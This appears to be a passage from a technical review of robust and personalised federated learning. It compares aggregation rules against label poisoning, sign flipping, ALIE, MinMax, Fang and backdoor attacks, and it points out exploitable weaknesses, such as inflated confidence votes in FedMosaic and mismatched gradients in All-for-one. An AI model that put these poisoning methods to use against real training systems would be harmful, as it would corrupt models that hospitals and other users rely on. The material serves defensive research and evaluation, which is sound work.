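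For neural networks, Peng and colleagues measured A instead of proving a bound on it, and it stayed bounded during training. They trained a small network on MNIST with ten clients, one of which had some of its labels changed from b to 9 − b. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for several Dirichlet parameters α, where a smaller α means the clients' data differ more. FABA removes the updates farthest from the mean, and LFighter groups the gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned.

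| α | Wrong labels at one client | Plain mean | Clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| 5 | 100% | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 92.8 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.0 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
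| 0.01 | 80% | 88.3 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 74.6 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The plain mean was best in every test at α = 0.01, where most clients hold little more than one digit. At α = 0.1, with all of one client's labels wrong, it was 11 points worse than FABA and LFighter. It was also visibly worse than the robust rules in softmax regression on clients with identical data. The advantage is narrower than the paper's title suggests, and Peng and colleagues recommend the plain mean only when clients differ greatly or the poisoning is mild. They did not test nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which greatly improved the trimmed mean in the earlier MNIST tests.

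*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) similarly reports that robust rules did not consistently beat a weighted mean when clients exchanged updates without a server.

### Performance on new cases

The results so far concern how well training reduces the loss. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) found that arbitrary messages can increase the generalisation error more than poisoned data can. This error is the difference between a model's loss on new cases and its loss on the honest clients' training data.

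The analysis measures stability, or how much replacing one honest data point can change the loss on any example. The server uses SMEA, which averages the n − f gradients that vary least among themselves. For convex losses with bounded gradients, an attack increases the instability by an amount proportional to the number of training steps.

| Share of adversarial clients | Arbitrary messages | Poisoned data |
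|---|---|---|
| Below one third | At most of order √(f/(n − f)) | f/(n − f) |
| One third or more | At least of order √(f/(n − 2f)) | f/(n − f) |

The proof uses an attack that reacts to what the honest clients send. Suppose there are 15 clients, five of them adversarial, and each honest client has one data point. Five honest clients send +1 and five send −1, so their average is 0. If the attackers all send 2, SMEA averages the ten values that vary least, which are the five 1s and the five 2s, and returns 1.5. If one honest client's data point is replaced so that it sends 0 instead of +1, the attackers notice the change and send an enormous number. SMEA discards those values and returns the new honest average, −0.1. Replacing one data point has moved the result by 1.6, and it does so again in every step.

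An attacker that poisons data cannot react this way, because it chooses its dataset before training and its gradients cannot exceed the limit of 1. With the same numbers, replacing one data point can change the model by at most 1.2 per unit of step size in each round. The difference grows as the share of adversarial clients approaches one half. With 49 out of 100, the attack in the proof causes a change of about 3.5, compared with at most 2 for poisoned data.

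Boudou and colleagues also simulated 15 clients, one to seven of them adversarial. Arbitrary messages caused a clearly larger generalisation error than the worst data poisoning for every number of adversarial clients. This held even when fewer than one third of clients were adversarial, where the theory has no matching lower bound. It remains an open question whether the gap in that range is more than a constant factor.

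The simulation used a linear loss and gave each client a single data point, whereas a hospital may have thousands of records. The terms in the table do not shrink as clients collect more data, but the generalisation error should. For any limited family of models, the loss on a large enough honest dataset is close to the loss on new cases, whatever the attackers send. The gap between the two attacks therefore probably matters most for clients with little data.

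### What limits the damage in each result

The four main results are compatible because they place different limits on the attacker.

| Work | What limits poisoned clients | Compared with arbitrary messages |
|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | Neither the amount nor the content of their data | Can steer the shared model to the same targets |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | Only the number of poisoned clients | Same order of excess training loss |
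| Peng and colleagues | The length of their gradients, because only labels change | Less harm; the plain mean can be the best rule |
| Boudou and colleagues | The length of their gradients, and data fixed in advance | Smaller generalisation error in the worst case |

The results on training loss and generalisation also make different assumptions about the clients' data. In the 2024 analysis by Farhadkhani and colleagues, honest clients draw new examples at every step, so they never fit the chance patterns of a fixed dataset. Boudou and colleagues study clients that reuse the same examples, as most real clients do.

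A server can impose some of these limits itself. Norm bounding restricts the length of every update, so even an arbitrary message has a finite A. If the limit is close to the usual length of honest updates and honest clients differ greatly, the bound for the plain mean is about as good as any rule can achieve. If honest clients are similar, the same limit still allows an attack that a robust rule would prevent.

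Boudou and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs to restrict clients further. A client would commit to a dataset before training and then prove that each update follows from it, without revealing the data. This would prevent clients from adapting their messages to other clients, but not from committing to false data, so the server would still need a defence against poisoning.

### Honest mistakes and missing clients

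A clinic with coding errors would usually mislabel only some of its records. In the tests by Peng and colleagues at α = 0.1, the plain mean reached 94.1% with no wrong labels, 94.2% when 40% of one client's labels were wrong and 93.7% when 60% were, so the errors made almost no difference. FABA did worse in the middle of the range, reaching 90.0% with 60% wrong labels and 94.3% with 80%. A client whose labels are nearly all wrong is probably easier to recognise than one with about half its labels wrong.

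Robust rules also handle wrong labels better than other attacks. In tests by Wang and colleagues with clients that differed considerably (ρ = 0.6), the trimmed mean, Krum and two kinds of median kept between 91.8% and 96.7% accuracy under label flipping. The worst attack on each rule reduced its accuracy to between 9.2% and 52.8%. An operator who expects only labelling errors could therefore choose a rule by its accuracy without attacks rather than under the worst attack.

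It also matters whether the errors are concentrated in a few clients or spread among all of them. In addition to f fully poisoned clients, Farhadkhani and colleagues consider b corrupted data points among the m that each client holds. The unavoidable excess loss is then of order

(f/n) · G²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ,

where σ² is a limit on the variance of gradients between examples at one client. They conclude that fully poisoned clients are the greater danger when clients differ substantially. This requires G² to be larger than σ², however, which need not be true. In the recovery-time example, the variance between patients was 100. If hospitals' true averages have a variance of 4, corrupting 5 of 100 hospitals contributes 0.05 · 4 = 0.2, while corrupting 5% of the records at every hospital contributes 0.05 · 100 = 5, ignoring constants. A rule that only compares hospitals can do little about errors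 that they all share.

A client that drops out causes an even more limited error. If k of n honest clients are missing, the average of the rest differs from the full average by at most kξ/(n − k). With one client in ten missing, this bound is one ninth of ξ, the distance from the full average to the most unusual client. Errors from random dropouts tend to cancel out over many rounds, and Avraham and colleagues' open training run tolerated frequent departures. A client missing from every round causes a lasting error, because the shared model never learns from its data.

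A bug that makes an update far too large belongs with arbitrary messages instead, although norm bounding is usually enough to contain it.

### What robust rules cost unusual honest clients

A robust rule can have the same effect on an honest client as a permanent dropout. The rows without wrong labels in the table from Peng and colleagues show how much accuracy robust rules lose when all ten clients are honest. When the clients had similar data (α = 5), every robust rule was within about half a point of the plain mean. When their data differed greatly (α = 0.01), clipping lost 3 points, FABA and LFighter about 8, and the trimmed mean more than 14. A model that failed completely on one of the ten digits would lose about 9 or 10 points, so these losses are consistent with a rule that discards most of the information from one or more clients.

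*Fed-Credit* (2024) found a smaller loss of accuracy for some rules in another test on MNIST without attackers. When clients held different mixes of digits, plain averaging, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median all reached about 96% accuracy. Multi-Krum reached 93.1%, Krum 85.3% and FLTrust 72.3%. Krum keeps only one client's update each round, so it is likely to miss digits that this client lacks. FLTrust learned more slowly than the others, which may explain part of its low score.

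The 2023 survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* goes too far in calling rules that exclude distant updates unsuitable for clients with different data, since NNM made such rules much more accurate under attack when clients differed. But if a rule always discards the update from a single unusual hospital, average accuracy may barely reflect the harm to that hospital.

Some tasks have no correct answer by which to judge an unusual client. Farhadkhani and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where honest users disagree about which words are abusive. Removing outliers can mean ignoring a minority's views, and an attacker can always claim that its data express a sincere opinion.

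One alternative is to look for bad data points instead of bad clients. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning*, Rokvic (2025) developed a method that estimates how much individual data points influence the model without showing the raw data to the server. Training could then exclude a hospital's miscoded records but keep its rare cases, as long as the method can distinguish the two.

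## What the experiments show about partial collaboration

So far the case for collaborating less has rested on error bounds and a simulation in which each client estimated a single number. In *Fine-Tuning Personalization*, Allouah and colleagues also tested partial collaboration on classification tasks. They trained models at collaboration levels from λ = 0 (local training) to λ = 1 (full collaboration) and measured the accuracy of each honest client's model on test data like its own.

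### Tests on websites and digits

The main tests used 20 clients and two tasks. A logistic regression model separated fraudulent websites from genuine ones in the Phishing dataset, and a convolutional neural network recognised the ten MNIST digits. The adversarial clients used sign flipping, and the honest clients combined gradients with nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) followed by the trimmed mean. Each result is an average over five runs. The table also includes tests from the paper's appendix.

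| Task and model | Data points per client | Dirichlet parameter α | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, logistic regression | 16, 48 or 128 | 3 | Sign flipping |
| Phishing, logistic regression | 128 | Several values, including 100 | Sign flipping |
| Phishing, logistic regression | 16, 48 or 128 | 3 or 10 | Auto-FOE |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 32 or 64 | 0.5, or the same mix for all | Sign flipping |
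| MNIST in two classes, logistic regression | 32 or 256 | Several values, including 3 | Sign flipping |

Auto-FOE is a version of Fall of Empires that adjusts its own strength. In the two-class version of MNIST, the model only had to classify each digit as below 5 or not.

Most clients had very little data. A client with 32 images spread evenly across the ten digits has about three of each. At α = 0.5, two images from the same client show the same digit about 25% of the time, as if the client held four equally common digits instead of ten.

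Allouah and colleagues plot accuracy against λ and state only one accuracy level in the text, so the next table mostly shows which λ gave higher accuracy.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| 9 of 20 clients adversarial | Full collaboration fell below 50% accuracy, and lowering λ could help substantially |
| 3 or 6 adversarial, MNIST with 32 or 64 images | A λ strictly between 0 and 1 did best |
| 3 adversarial, Phishing | An intermediate λ again did best in some settings |
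| 48 or 128 websites per client | Full collaboration could do worse than a lower λ |
| 128 websites per client, very different class mixes | Full collaboration could do worse than a lower λ |

In the Phishing tests with nine adversarial clients, full collaboration was less than 50% accurate, which is worse than always guessing each client's more common class. If the clients' mixes of the two classes follow a Dirichlet distribution with α = 3, that guess is right about 66% of the time.

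The researchers also used the Phishing dataset to compare full collaboration with local training. When clients had more data, a smaller share of adversarial clients was enough to make local training the better choice, as the theory predicts. The intermediate λ also helped in a larger group of 200 clients, each holding 32 images from the two-class version of MNIST.

The theory covers only two classes and strongly convex losses, but partial collaboration also helped in tests with a convolutional network that has ten classes and more than four million parameters. These tests are the paper's best evidence that partial collaboration works for neural networks, although they don't show that the formula for λ also applies to them.

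### Why nine adversarial clients were too many

With 20 clients, going from six adversarial clients to nine raises the lowest possible robustness coefficient from 0.75 to 4.5, so the possible squared error becomes six times as large. With nine adversarial clients (45%), a worst-case guarantee for a shared model is possible only if B² is below about 0.22.

To see how the failure happens, suppose that most honest clients have a gradient of +1 for some parameter, but two have −1 because their few data points are unusual. The adversarial clients all send −1.

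With six adversarial clients, the 14 honest gradients average 0.71. NNM turns each +1 into 0.71 and each −1 into −0.14. The trimmed mean then drops the six highest and six lowest values and averages the rest to 0.5. This has the right sign but is smaller than the honest average.

With nine adversarial clients, the 11 honest gradients average 0.64. The nine attackers and two unusual honest clients all send −1, so NNM leaves these eleven values at −1. The trimmed mean then drops nine values from each end, and the two that remain are both −1, so two unusual honest clients are enough for the attackers to reverse the shared update.

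Lowering λ protects a client whose own gradient is +1. Its combined gradient is (1 − λ) · 1 + λ · (−1) = 1 − 2λ, which has the right sign only when λ is below 0.5. The failure depends on honest clients disagreeing, because if they had all sent +1, the trimmed mean would have returned +1 even with nine attackers. Clients with 16 or 32 data points often disagree by chance, even if their class mixes are the same.

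### Choosing λ after seeing the results

Allouah and colleagues define fine-tuned personalisation as choosing λ "in retrospect", after seeing how well each value performed. The chosen λ can never look worse than local training or full collaboration, because each of these corresponds to one of the values compared.

Random variation adds to this advantage. If ten values of λ are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent random error of about one percentage point, the highest of the ten measurements will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Averaging over five runs reduces the errors, and neighbouring values of λ probably have similar errors, so the actual effect may be slight. Still, small peaks in the middle of a curve are weak evidence that an intermediate λ is better.

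A client that must choose λ in advance will sometimes choose badly, so it will gain less from partial collaboration than the curves show. This caveat does not apply to the failure of full collaboration with nine adversarial clients, because full collaboration fixes λ at 1.

Within each test, the honest clients also share the same λ, although according to the theory, each client should use its own value. The tests may therefore underestimate what clients could achieve with individually chosen values. The reported results are averages over clients, which can hide a client that does much worse than it would by training alone.

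### Small tasks and matched test data

The clients' small datasets affect the balance between local training and collaboration. The tests support the claim that more local data favours less collaboration, but the dataset sizes at which one choice began to outperform another apply only to these tasks.

The tasks were probably small partly because the algorithm requires so much computation. Each of the four MNIST settings took up to 72 hours on a server with two graphics processors, even though no client had more than 64 images.

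The test data had the same mix of classes as each client's training data. This is reasonable for a hospital whose future patients will resemble its past ones, but it favours a model that has learned the local mix. Suppose 90% of the websites that one client sees are genuine. A local model that calls every website genuine is right 90% of the time, so it scores higher than a shared model that recognises both kinds 85% of the time. If half of the websites are later fraudulent, the local model's accuracy falls to 50% and the shared model's stays at 85%. A test with a changed class mix could therefore favour a higher λ.

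The way the clients differed could have the opposite effect. Only their mix of classes varied, so one good classifier could work for all of them. If the inputs themselves differ, such a classifier may not exist, and the best λ could be lower than in these tests.

### How much depends on the attack

Sign flipping does not adapt to the defence or to the client under attack. In the algorithm for partial collaboration, every client sends its current model to all the others, so an adversarial client could send each honest client a different gradient designed to harm that client's model. Allouah and colleagues did not test such an attack. They did test Auto-FOE, a stronger attack than sign flipping, but they plot those results without discussing them.

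Wider evidence shows that results from a single attack can be misleading. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FLPoison, a benchmark that compares 15 attacks and 17 defences under the same conditions. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one or several passes over each client's local data per round. Clients had either identical class mixes or different ones (α = 0.5). In each of the 2,040 combinations, the clients trained one shared model.

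Eight of the attacks construct harmful updates directly. Besides those introduced earlier, they include random noise and the Fang attack, which creates updates that Krum will select. MinMax moves its update as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. MinSum places a similar limit on the sum of squared distances from its update to the honest ones.

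The table shows the accuracy of the shared model in per cent, averaged over the defences, for training with one local pass per round.

| Attack | MNIST, same mix | MNIST, different mixes | CIFAR-10, same mix | CIFAR-10, different mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 | 74.7 | 63.0 |
| Sign flipping | 51.5 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| Random noise | 58.0 | 66.2 | 52.1 | 42.8 |
| ALIE | 88.7 | 31.6 | 74.4 | 57.7 |
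| Fall of Empires | 67.3 | 42.1 | 69.5 | 55.3 |
| Fang | 67.6 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 29.1 |
| MinMax | 87.2 | 27.6 | 67.1 | 49.9 |
| MinSum | 87.9 | 26.0 | 66.8 | 50.6 |
| Mimic | 95.9 | 91.2 | 67.5 | 56.5 |

Sign flipping was the most harmful of the eight attacks on MNIST when clients had the same class mix. When their mixes differed, MinSum, MinMax and ALIE did much more damage. On CIFAR-10 with different mixes, the Fang attack was the worst by a wide margin. A test that used only sign flipping would therefore have underestimated the danger when class mixes differ, which is when partial collaboration is supposed to help.

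MinMax can send more harmful values when honest clients differ more, whereas sign flipping does not adjust to those differences. If the honest clients send values between 0.8 and 1.2 that average 1, the MinMax attacker can go no lower than 0.8. If they send −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which also average 1, the attacker can send −1 and push the model the wrong way.

An attack's settings also affect how much damage it does. ALIE had little effect on CIFAR-10 when clients had the same mix of data, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small shift that its standard formula produced. If a defence withstands ALIE, it may be because it was tested only against a badly tuned version.

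Differences between clients did not consistently raise or lower the success rate of backdoor attacks. On MNIST with one training pass per round, an attack that adds a mark to training pictures succeeded 50.1% of the time when clients had the same mix of data and 89.8% when they had different mixes. The success rate of an attack that splits the mark among several clients fell from 45.1% with the same mix to 18.4% with different mixes.

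Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of adversarial clients on MNIST from 5 to 24 out of 50. Accuracy fell by about 35% under sign flipping and about 15% under random noise. The best collaboration level therefore probably depends on both the number of attackers and the attack they use.

Many attacks assume that adversarial clients coordinate, which would be hard to arrange across thousands of phones. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) found in tests on six datasets that attackers who act independently can still get past eight defences and do more harm than six earlier attacks.

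### How much depends on the defence

The same benchmark shows how much accuracy each defence kept on average across the attacks that choose updates directly. The table again covers training with one local pass per round. The defence DnC removes updates that stand out in the direction where updates vary most.

| Defence | MNIST, same mix | MNIST, different mixes | CIFAR-10, same mix | CIFAR-10, different mixes |
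|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Norm bounding | 82.6 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 63.5 |
| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 52.3 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 |

Every defence did worse when clients held different mixes of data, and on MNIST the trimmed mean performed worse than plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for such clients. *ProDiGy*, a 2025 paper that proposes another aggregation rule, reports the same weakness in earlier defences and claims a significant improvement for its own rule.

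Some of the benchmark's own results don't support so strong a conclusion. When clients made several passes over their data in each round, six defences kept more than 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with different mixes. FLTrust also did well throughout, but the server's trusted data there came from the same distribution as the clients' data. In the earlier tests on heart recordings, where the trusted data came from a separate source, FLTrust failed under most attacks.

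The benchmark provides little evidence about the exact defence that Allouah and colleagues used, because NNM is not among the 17 defences tested. A better defence makes the group's gradient more reliable and raises the best λ, so each curve of accuracy against λ applies only to one pair of attack and defence.

Personalised methods have the same problem. *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) introduces a method in which clients send one bit per parameter. On Fashion MNIST, it beat a geometric median when more than 30% of clients were adversarial, but it did worse than other one-bit defences under sign-flipping attacks.

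Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers usually test defences separately and against few attacks. For instance, in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) report that their method clearly outperforms older rules, but they test it against label flipping, sign flipping and random noise, none of which adapts to the defence.

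### The comparison that is missing

An honest client needs to know how a shared model, a mixture, a partly shared model and a local model would each perform on its own data under the same attacks. Existing studies compare only some of these models.

| Study | Shared model | Mixture with weight λ | Private or partly shared model | Local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
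| Li and colleagues | Yes | A related method, in one comparison | Ditto | Yes |
| Werner and colleagues | Yes | No | Ditto and clustering | Yes |
| Toso and colleagues | Yes | No | Shared representation | Only a weak baseline, in one test |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |

Li and colleagues come closest to covering all four columns, but none of their three attacks adapts to the defence. The only experiments in which Werner and colleagues compared all their methods had no attackers.

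*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tests private final layers together with Krum, which protects the shared layers. It concludes that personalisation deals with differences between honest clients, robust aggregation deals with attackers, and neither can replace the other. This supports combining the two, but leaves open how a combined method compares with a mixture at a well-chosen λ.

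A decisive comparison could work as follows.

1. Researchers take clients that differ naturally, such as hospitals or writers, and vary the amount of data each holds from a few dozen points to several thousand.
2. They train all four kinds of model on the same clients, with the same network, the same robust rule and equal effort spent on tuning.
3. They fix every setting, including λ, before looking at the test data. They also report the best λ in hindsight, so that the difference shows what it costs to choose in advance.
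4. They design several attacks specifically against each method and report the most harmful one, as well as results with no attackers and with clients that simply have wrong labels.
5. They test each client on new cases with its usual class mix and again with a changed mix.

For a fair comparison, each method has to face an attack aimed at its own weak point, and all attackers should control the same number of clients and have the same information. Otherwise a method might look robust only because it faced a weaker attack.

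The results should report accuracy for the worst-served client as well as the average. Suppose local training gives each of ten clients 80% accuracy, while a shared model gives nine of them 88% and the tenth 50%. The shared model raises the average to 84.2%, but the tenth client loses 30 percentage points.

It is hard to identify the worst-served client because chance makes some clients look worse than others. If ten clients all have a true accuracy of 80% and each has 100 test cases, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 74%. Researchers should compare each client's models on the same test cases and repeat the training several times. They could also report how many clients did worse than they would have by training alone.

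Such a comparison could help decide between the competing views. If a mixture with λ fixed in advance beat both local training and the shared model under the worst attack, it would support collaborating less. If a shared representation did better still, and no client lost much by using it, sharing only part of the model would be better. If the robust shared model did as well as both of these methods for nearly every client, the extra computing that personalisation needs would be hard to justify.

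The tests would take considerable but not prohibitive time. At the speed of the MNIST tests by Allouah and colleagues, trying five attacks on one setting of the mixture would take up to 15 days on their server. Testing the other methods or any larger datasets would add to that.

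## Whether a client can choose its collaboration level in practice

A client that must fix λ before training cannot calculate it directly, because the formulas depend on quantities that no client knows: the number of adversarial clients f, how much honest clients differ (Δ or G), and how far the client's own distribution lies from the group's (b or Φ). Its own data can help it estimate some of these, but for others it must rely on what other clients send, which may be false.

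### What a client can estimate

| Quantity | What the client can use | What adversarial clients can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error of its own estimate, v | Its own data | Nothing |
| Distance from the group, b or Φ | Its own data and the group's result | Shift the group's result |
| Spread of honest clients, Δ or G | Other clients' updates | Make the spread look larger or smaller |
| Number of adversarial clients, f | Outside knowledge, such as identity checks | Pass for unusual honest clients |

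Even the distance from the group is hard to estimate with little data. The hospital with 20 records has a true average of 12 days and the group's is 10, so b² is 4. The hospital's sample average has a variance of 5, so its expected squared gap from the group's average is 9. The hospital can subtract 5 to estimate b², but the estimate has a standard deviation of about 11. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate is negative about half the time, which would suggest that the hospital is no different from the group. With 100 records, the estimate is negative about 16% of the time.

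Attackers who shift the group's figure also change this gap, but that does not mislead the hospital about λ, because Grimberg and colleagues' formula depends only on the total error of the group's figure, whatever caused it.

A client can estimate the spread of honest clients with a median, which limits the effect of false reports. Suppose 4 of 20 clients are adversarial and a client sorts all 20 updates by their distance from its own. Whatever the attackers send, the tenth smallest distance lies between the sixth and tenth smallest of the 16 honest distances. However, this median gives little information about the most unusual honest clients, which contribute most to G.

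It is impossible to estimate f from the updates, because adversarial clients can send the same updates as unusual honest ones. The value of f has to be assumed, based on who the clients are and how hard it would be to take control of them.

### Setting f too low or too high

Most of the harm from a wrong f occurs in the aggregation rule. In the example where five honest clients send values from 0.8 to 1.2 and two attackers send −50, the trimmed mean is 0.9 if the server sets f = 2. With f = 1, one −50 remains and the result is about −9.2. With f = 3, only the middle value remains, so the result is again 0.9.

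Setting f too high does no harm in this example because the honest clients nearly agree. When honest clients differ greatly, setting it too high discards useful information. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the trimmed mean lost more than 14 points of accuracy when ten honest clients each held data for little more than one digit.

A server that selects clients at random also needs to tolerate more adversarial clients than the average round contains. If 10% of a large population is adversarial and the server draws 50 clients per round, it gets five adversarial clients on average, but more than five in about 38% of rounds and more than ten in about 1%.

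The choice of λ is much less sensitive to f. In the simulation with 600 clients, if 50 were adversarial but a client expected 150, it would choose a λ of 0.49 instead of 0.67, and its error would be about 15% above the minimum according to the formula. If it expected 50 and there were 150, its error would be about 13% above the minimum. The second figure assumes that the aggregation rule still works with 150 attackers. A trimmed mean that drops only 50 values from each end could leave in 100 of the attackers' values.

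### Testing values of λ on held-out data

The simplest way to choose λ avoids estimating any of these quantities.

1. The client sets aside some of its data, say 100 points.
2. It trains a model on the rest at each of several levels, such as λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
3. It measures each model's accuracy on the held-out points.
4. It keeps the most accurate model.

Adversarial clients cannot change the held-out data, and the test measures finished models. Its results therefore include any loss of ordinary accuracy caused by an attack, but they do not reveal a backdoor.

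The main problem is random error in measured accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 100 held-out examples has a standard error of √(0.8 · 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same examples doesn't necessarily help much. Suppose their true accuracies are 80% and 83%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of examples. The measured difference then has a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points, and the client picks the worse model about one time in five. With 1,000 held-out examples, it picks the worse model less than 1% of the time.

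Some clients in the MNIST tests of partial collaboration had only 32 images. If such a client held out eight of them to choose its collaboration level, it would lose a quarter of its training data, and its accuracy estimate would have a standard error of 14 percentage points at 80% accuracy. Clients with so little data, which most need help from others, are therefore the least able to choose how much to collaborate.

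Cross-validation uses scarce data better. The client divides its data into, say, five parts and holds out each part in turn. But to test five values of λ, it must train 25 models, 20 of them with other clients' help. Mixing a finished shared model with a local one, as described earlier, takes less work because the client can test different mixtures without further communication.

A rough choice of λ may be good enough. When a client estimates an average and the two errors are independent, λ = 0.5 gives a squared error at most 12.5% above the minimum as long as the group's squared error is between half and twice the client's own. It does at least as well as local training unless the group's squared error is more than three times the client's own. A client with too little data to compare several values could use λ = 0.5 unless the shared model is clearly much worse than its local one.

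### Choosing collaborators by their gradients

A client can also adjust its collaboration during training. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* does this with an algorithm called All-for-one, in which every client computes gradients at every other client's model. Client i compares client k's gradient with its own using the ratio

r = 1 − ‖∇Lₖ(θᵢ) − ∇Lᵢ(θᵢ)‖²/‖∇Lᵢ(θᵢ)‖²,

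and treats negative values as 0. If r is 0, client i ignores client k. In one version of the algorithm, the weight on client k's gradient grows in proportion to r. In the other, client i accepts every client whose r reaches a chosen threshold. Both versions give more weight to clients with less noisy gradients.

For example, suppose client i has the loss ½θ² and client k has ½(θ − 1)². Their gradients are θ and θ − 1, which always differ by 1. The value of r is about 0.94 at θ = 4, 0.75 at θ = 2, and 0 at θ = 1. Client i therefore collaborates while it is far from its own best model and stops when client k's gradient would no longer bring it closer. It does not need the values of Φ or G in advance.

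The client must estimate r from extra batches of data, and noise can make similar clients look different. Suppose two clients have the same true gradient, with a squared length of 1, and each measurement adds noise with a variance of 1. On average, the measured squared difference between the gradients is then 2, and so is the measured squared length of the client's own gradient. The estimate of r is therefore near 0, and the client may reject an ideal partner. Larger batches reduce this problem, but a client with little data cannot use them.

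The researchers tested the method on four real datasets. On CIFAR-10, divided among 20 clients in clusters, the threshold version reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for local training and 30.8% for plain averaging. On handwritten digits, heart disease records and brain scans, it scored within 0.2 points of local training.

The paper claims that adaptive selection makes training more robust to adversarial clients, but its main experiments include none. The method calculates r from different batches than the ones it uses to update the model, and in the experiments it recalculated the weights only every few batches. An adversarial client could therefore send a similar gradient for the comparison and a harmful one of any size for the update. Checking or clipping the gradients used in each update would limit this attack.

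### Sharing predictions instead of models

*Whom to Trust?* introduces FedMosaic, in which clients share predictions on a public dataset that has no labels. The method repeats three steps.

1. Each client predicts a class for every public example and adds a confidence score.
2. The server adds up the scores for each class and labels each example with the class that has the highest total.
3. Each client continues training on its own data and the newly labelled public data.

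In the third step, a client minimises its loss on its own data plus w times its loss on the public data, where

w = exp(1 − public loss/own loss).

If the two losses are equal, w is 1. It falls to 0.37 if the public loss is twice as high and to 0.05 if it is four times as high. A client whose data conflict with the group's labels therefore moves towards local training without knowing f or Φ.

The formula uses the loss on the client's training data, which can be misleadingly low because a flexible model may fit a few dozen examples almost perfectly. If the training loss falls to 0.01 while the public loss is 0.1, w is about 0.0001, and the client stops learning from the group just when it is overfitting. Using the loss on held-out data would avoid this, but small clients have little data to set aside.

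The table shows average accuracy in per cent. DomainNet contains pictures in six styles, such as sketches and paintings, and Office-10 contains pictures of objects from four sources. FedMosaic has two figures where the researchers tested two kinds of confidence score.

| Test | Local training | Ditto | FedMosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 88.0 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet class mixes | 83.9 | 83.9 | 86.2 |
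| DomainNet, one style per client | 65.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| DomainNet, one style and two classes per client | 84.6 | 81.5 | 87.4 and 88.4 |
| Office-10, one source and two classes per client | 86.8 | 80.6 | 89.1 and 89.4 |

In the last two tests, all six other personalised methods did worse than local training. The researchers conclude that many such methods fail to justify collaboration. The warning is fair, but these tests favour local training because a local model has to distinguish only two classes. When each DomainNet client had all ten classes in one style, Ditto beat local training for all six clients.

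FedMosaic also had an advantage over local training because its public examples came from the same source as the clients' data and covered the classes evenly. When the researchers made the public data less balanced, FedMosaic's accuracy fell, but never below that of local training.

The researchers argue that FedMosaic should resist Byzantine clients because a client can send only one class per example, but they did not test this. In their closest experiment, one of five clients had wrong labels, and its w fell almost to zero. This shows that a client with bad data ignores the others, but it doesn't show that the others are safe from that client.

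The confidence scores are vulnerable because each client reports its own. If nine honest clients vote "cat" with a score of 0.1 each, their total is 0.9, so one attacker can outvote them by voting "dog" with a score of 1. Capping scores at 1 would not prevent this. If attackers changed most of the labels, honest clients would notice a high public loss and reduce w. But if attackers changed only 30 of 3,000 labels, the average loss might barely rise, so a targeted attack could go unnoticed.

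### What choosing costs in communication

Partial collaboration requires a lot of communication when each client runs its own federated procedure. The network Allouah and colleagues used in their MNIST tests has more than four million parameters, or about 16 MB at 32 bits each. With one shared model, a client uploads 16 MB per round. If 20 clients each run their own procedure, each client uploads 608 MB per round, because it sends its model to the 19 others and returns a gradient to each of them. Testing three values of λ (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) would raise this to about 1.8 GB per round.

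A few hospitals with fast connections could manage this, but phones could not. All-for-one has the same problem and also needs extra gradients to calculate its weights. FedMosaic clients send far less data. For 10,000 public examples in ten classes, a client can send each label in 4 bits and each confidence score in 8 bits, for a total of 15 KB. Sending the parameters of the model in that example would take 2.6 MB.

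### The conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation shows the server only the total of the clients' updates, but the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing all need the individual updates. If nine clients send 1 and an attacker sends −59, the server receives a total of −50, the same as if all ten clients had sent −5. All-for-one has the same problem, because a client that chooses its partners must see each partner's gradient.

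One compromise is to average the updates within small groups and apply a robust rule to the group averages, as in bucketing. Larger groups protect privacy better but make robust aggregation harder. If 20 clients are split into groups of two, four attackers can corrupt at most four of the ten averages, but with groups of five they can corrupt all four averages.

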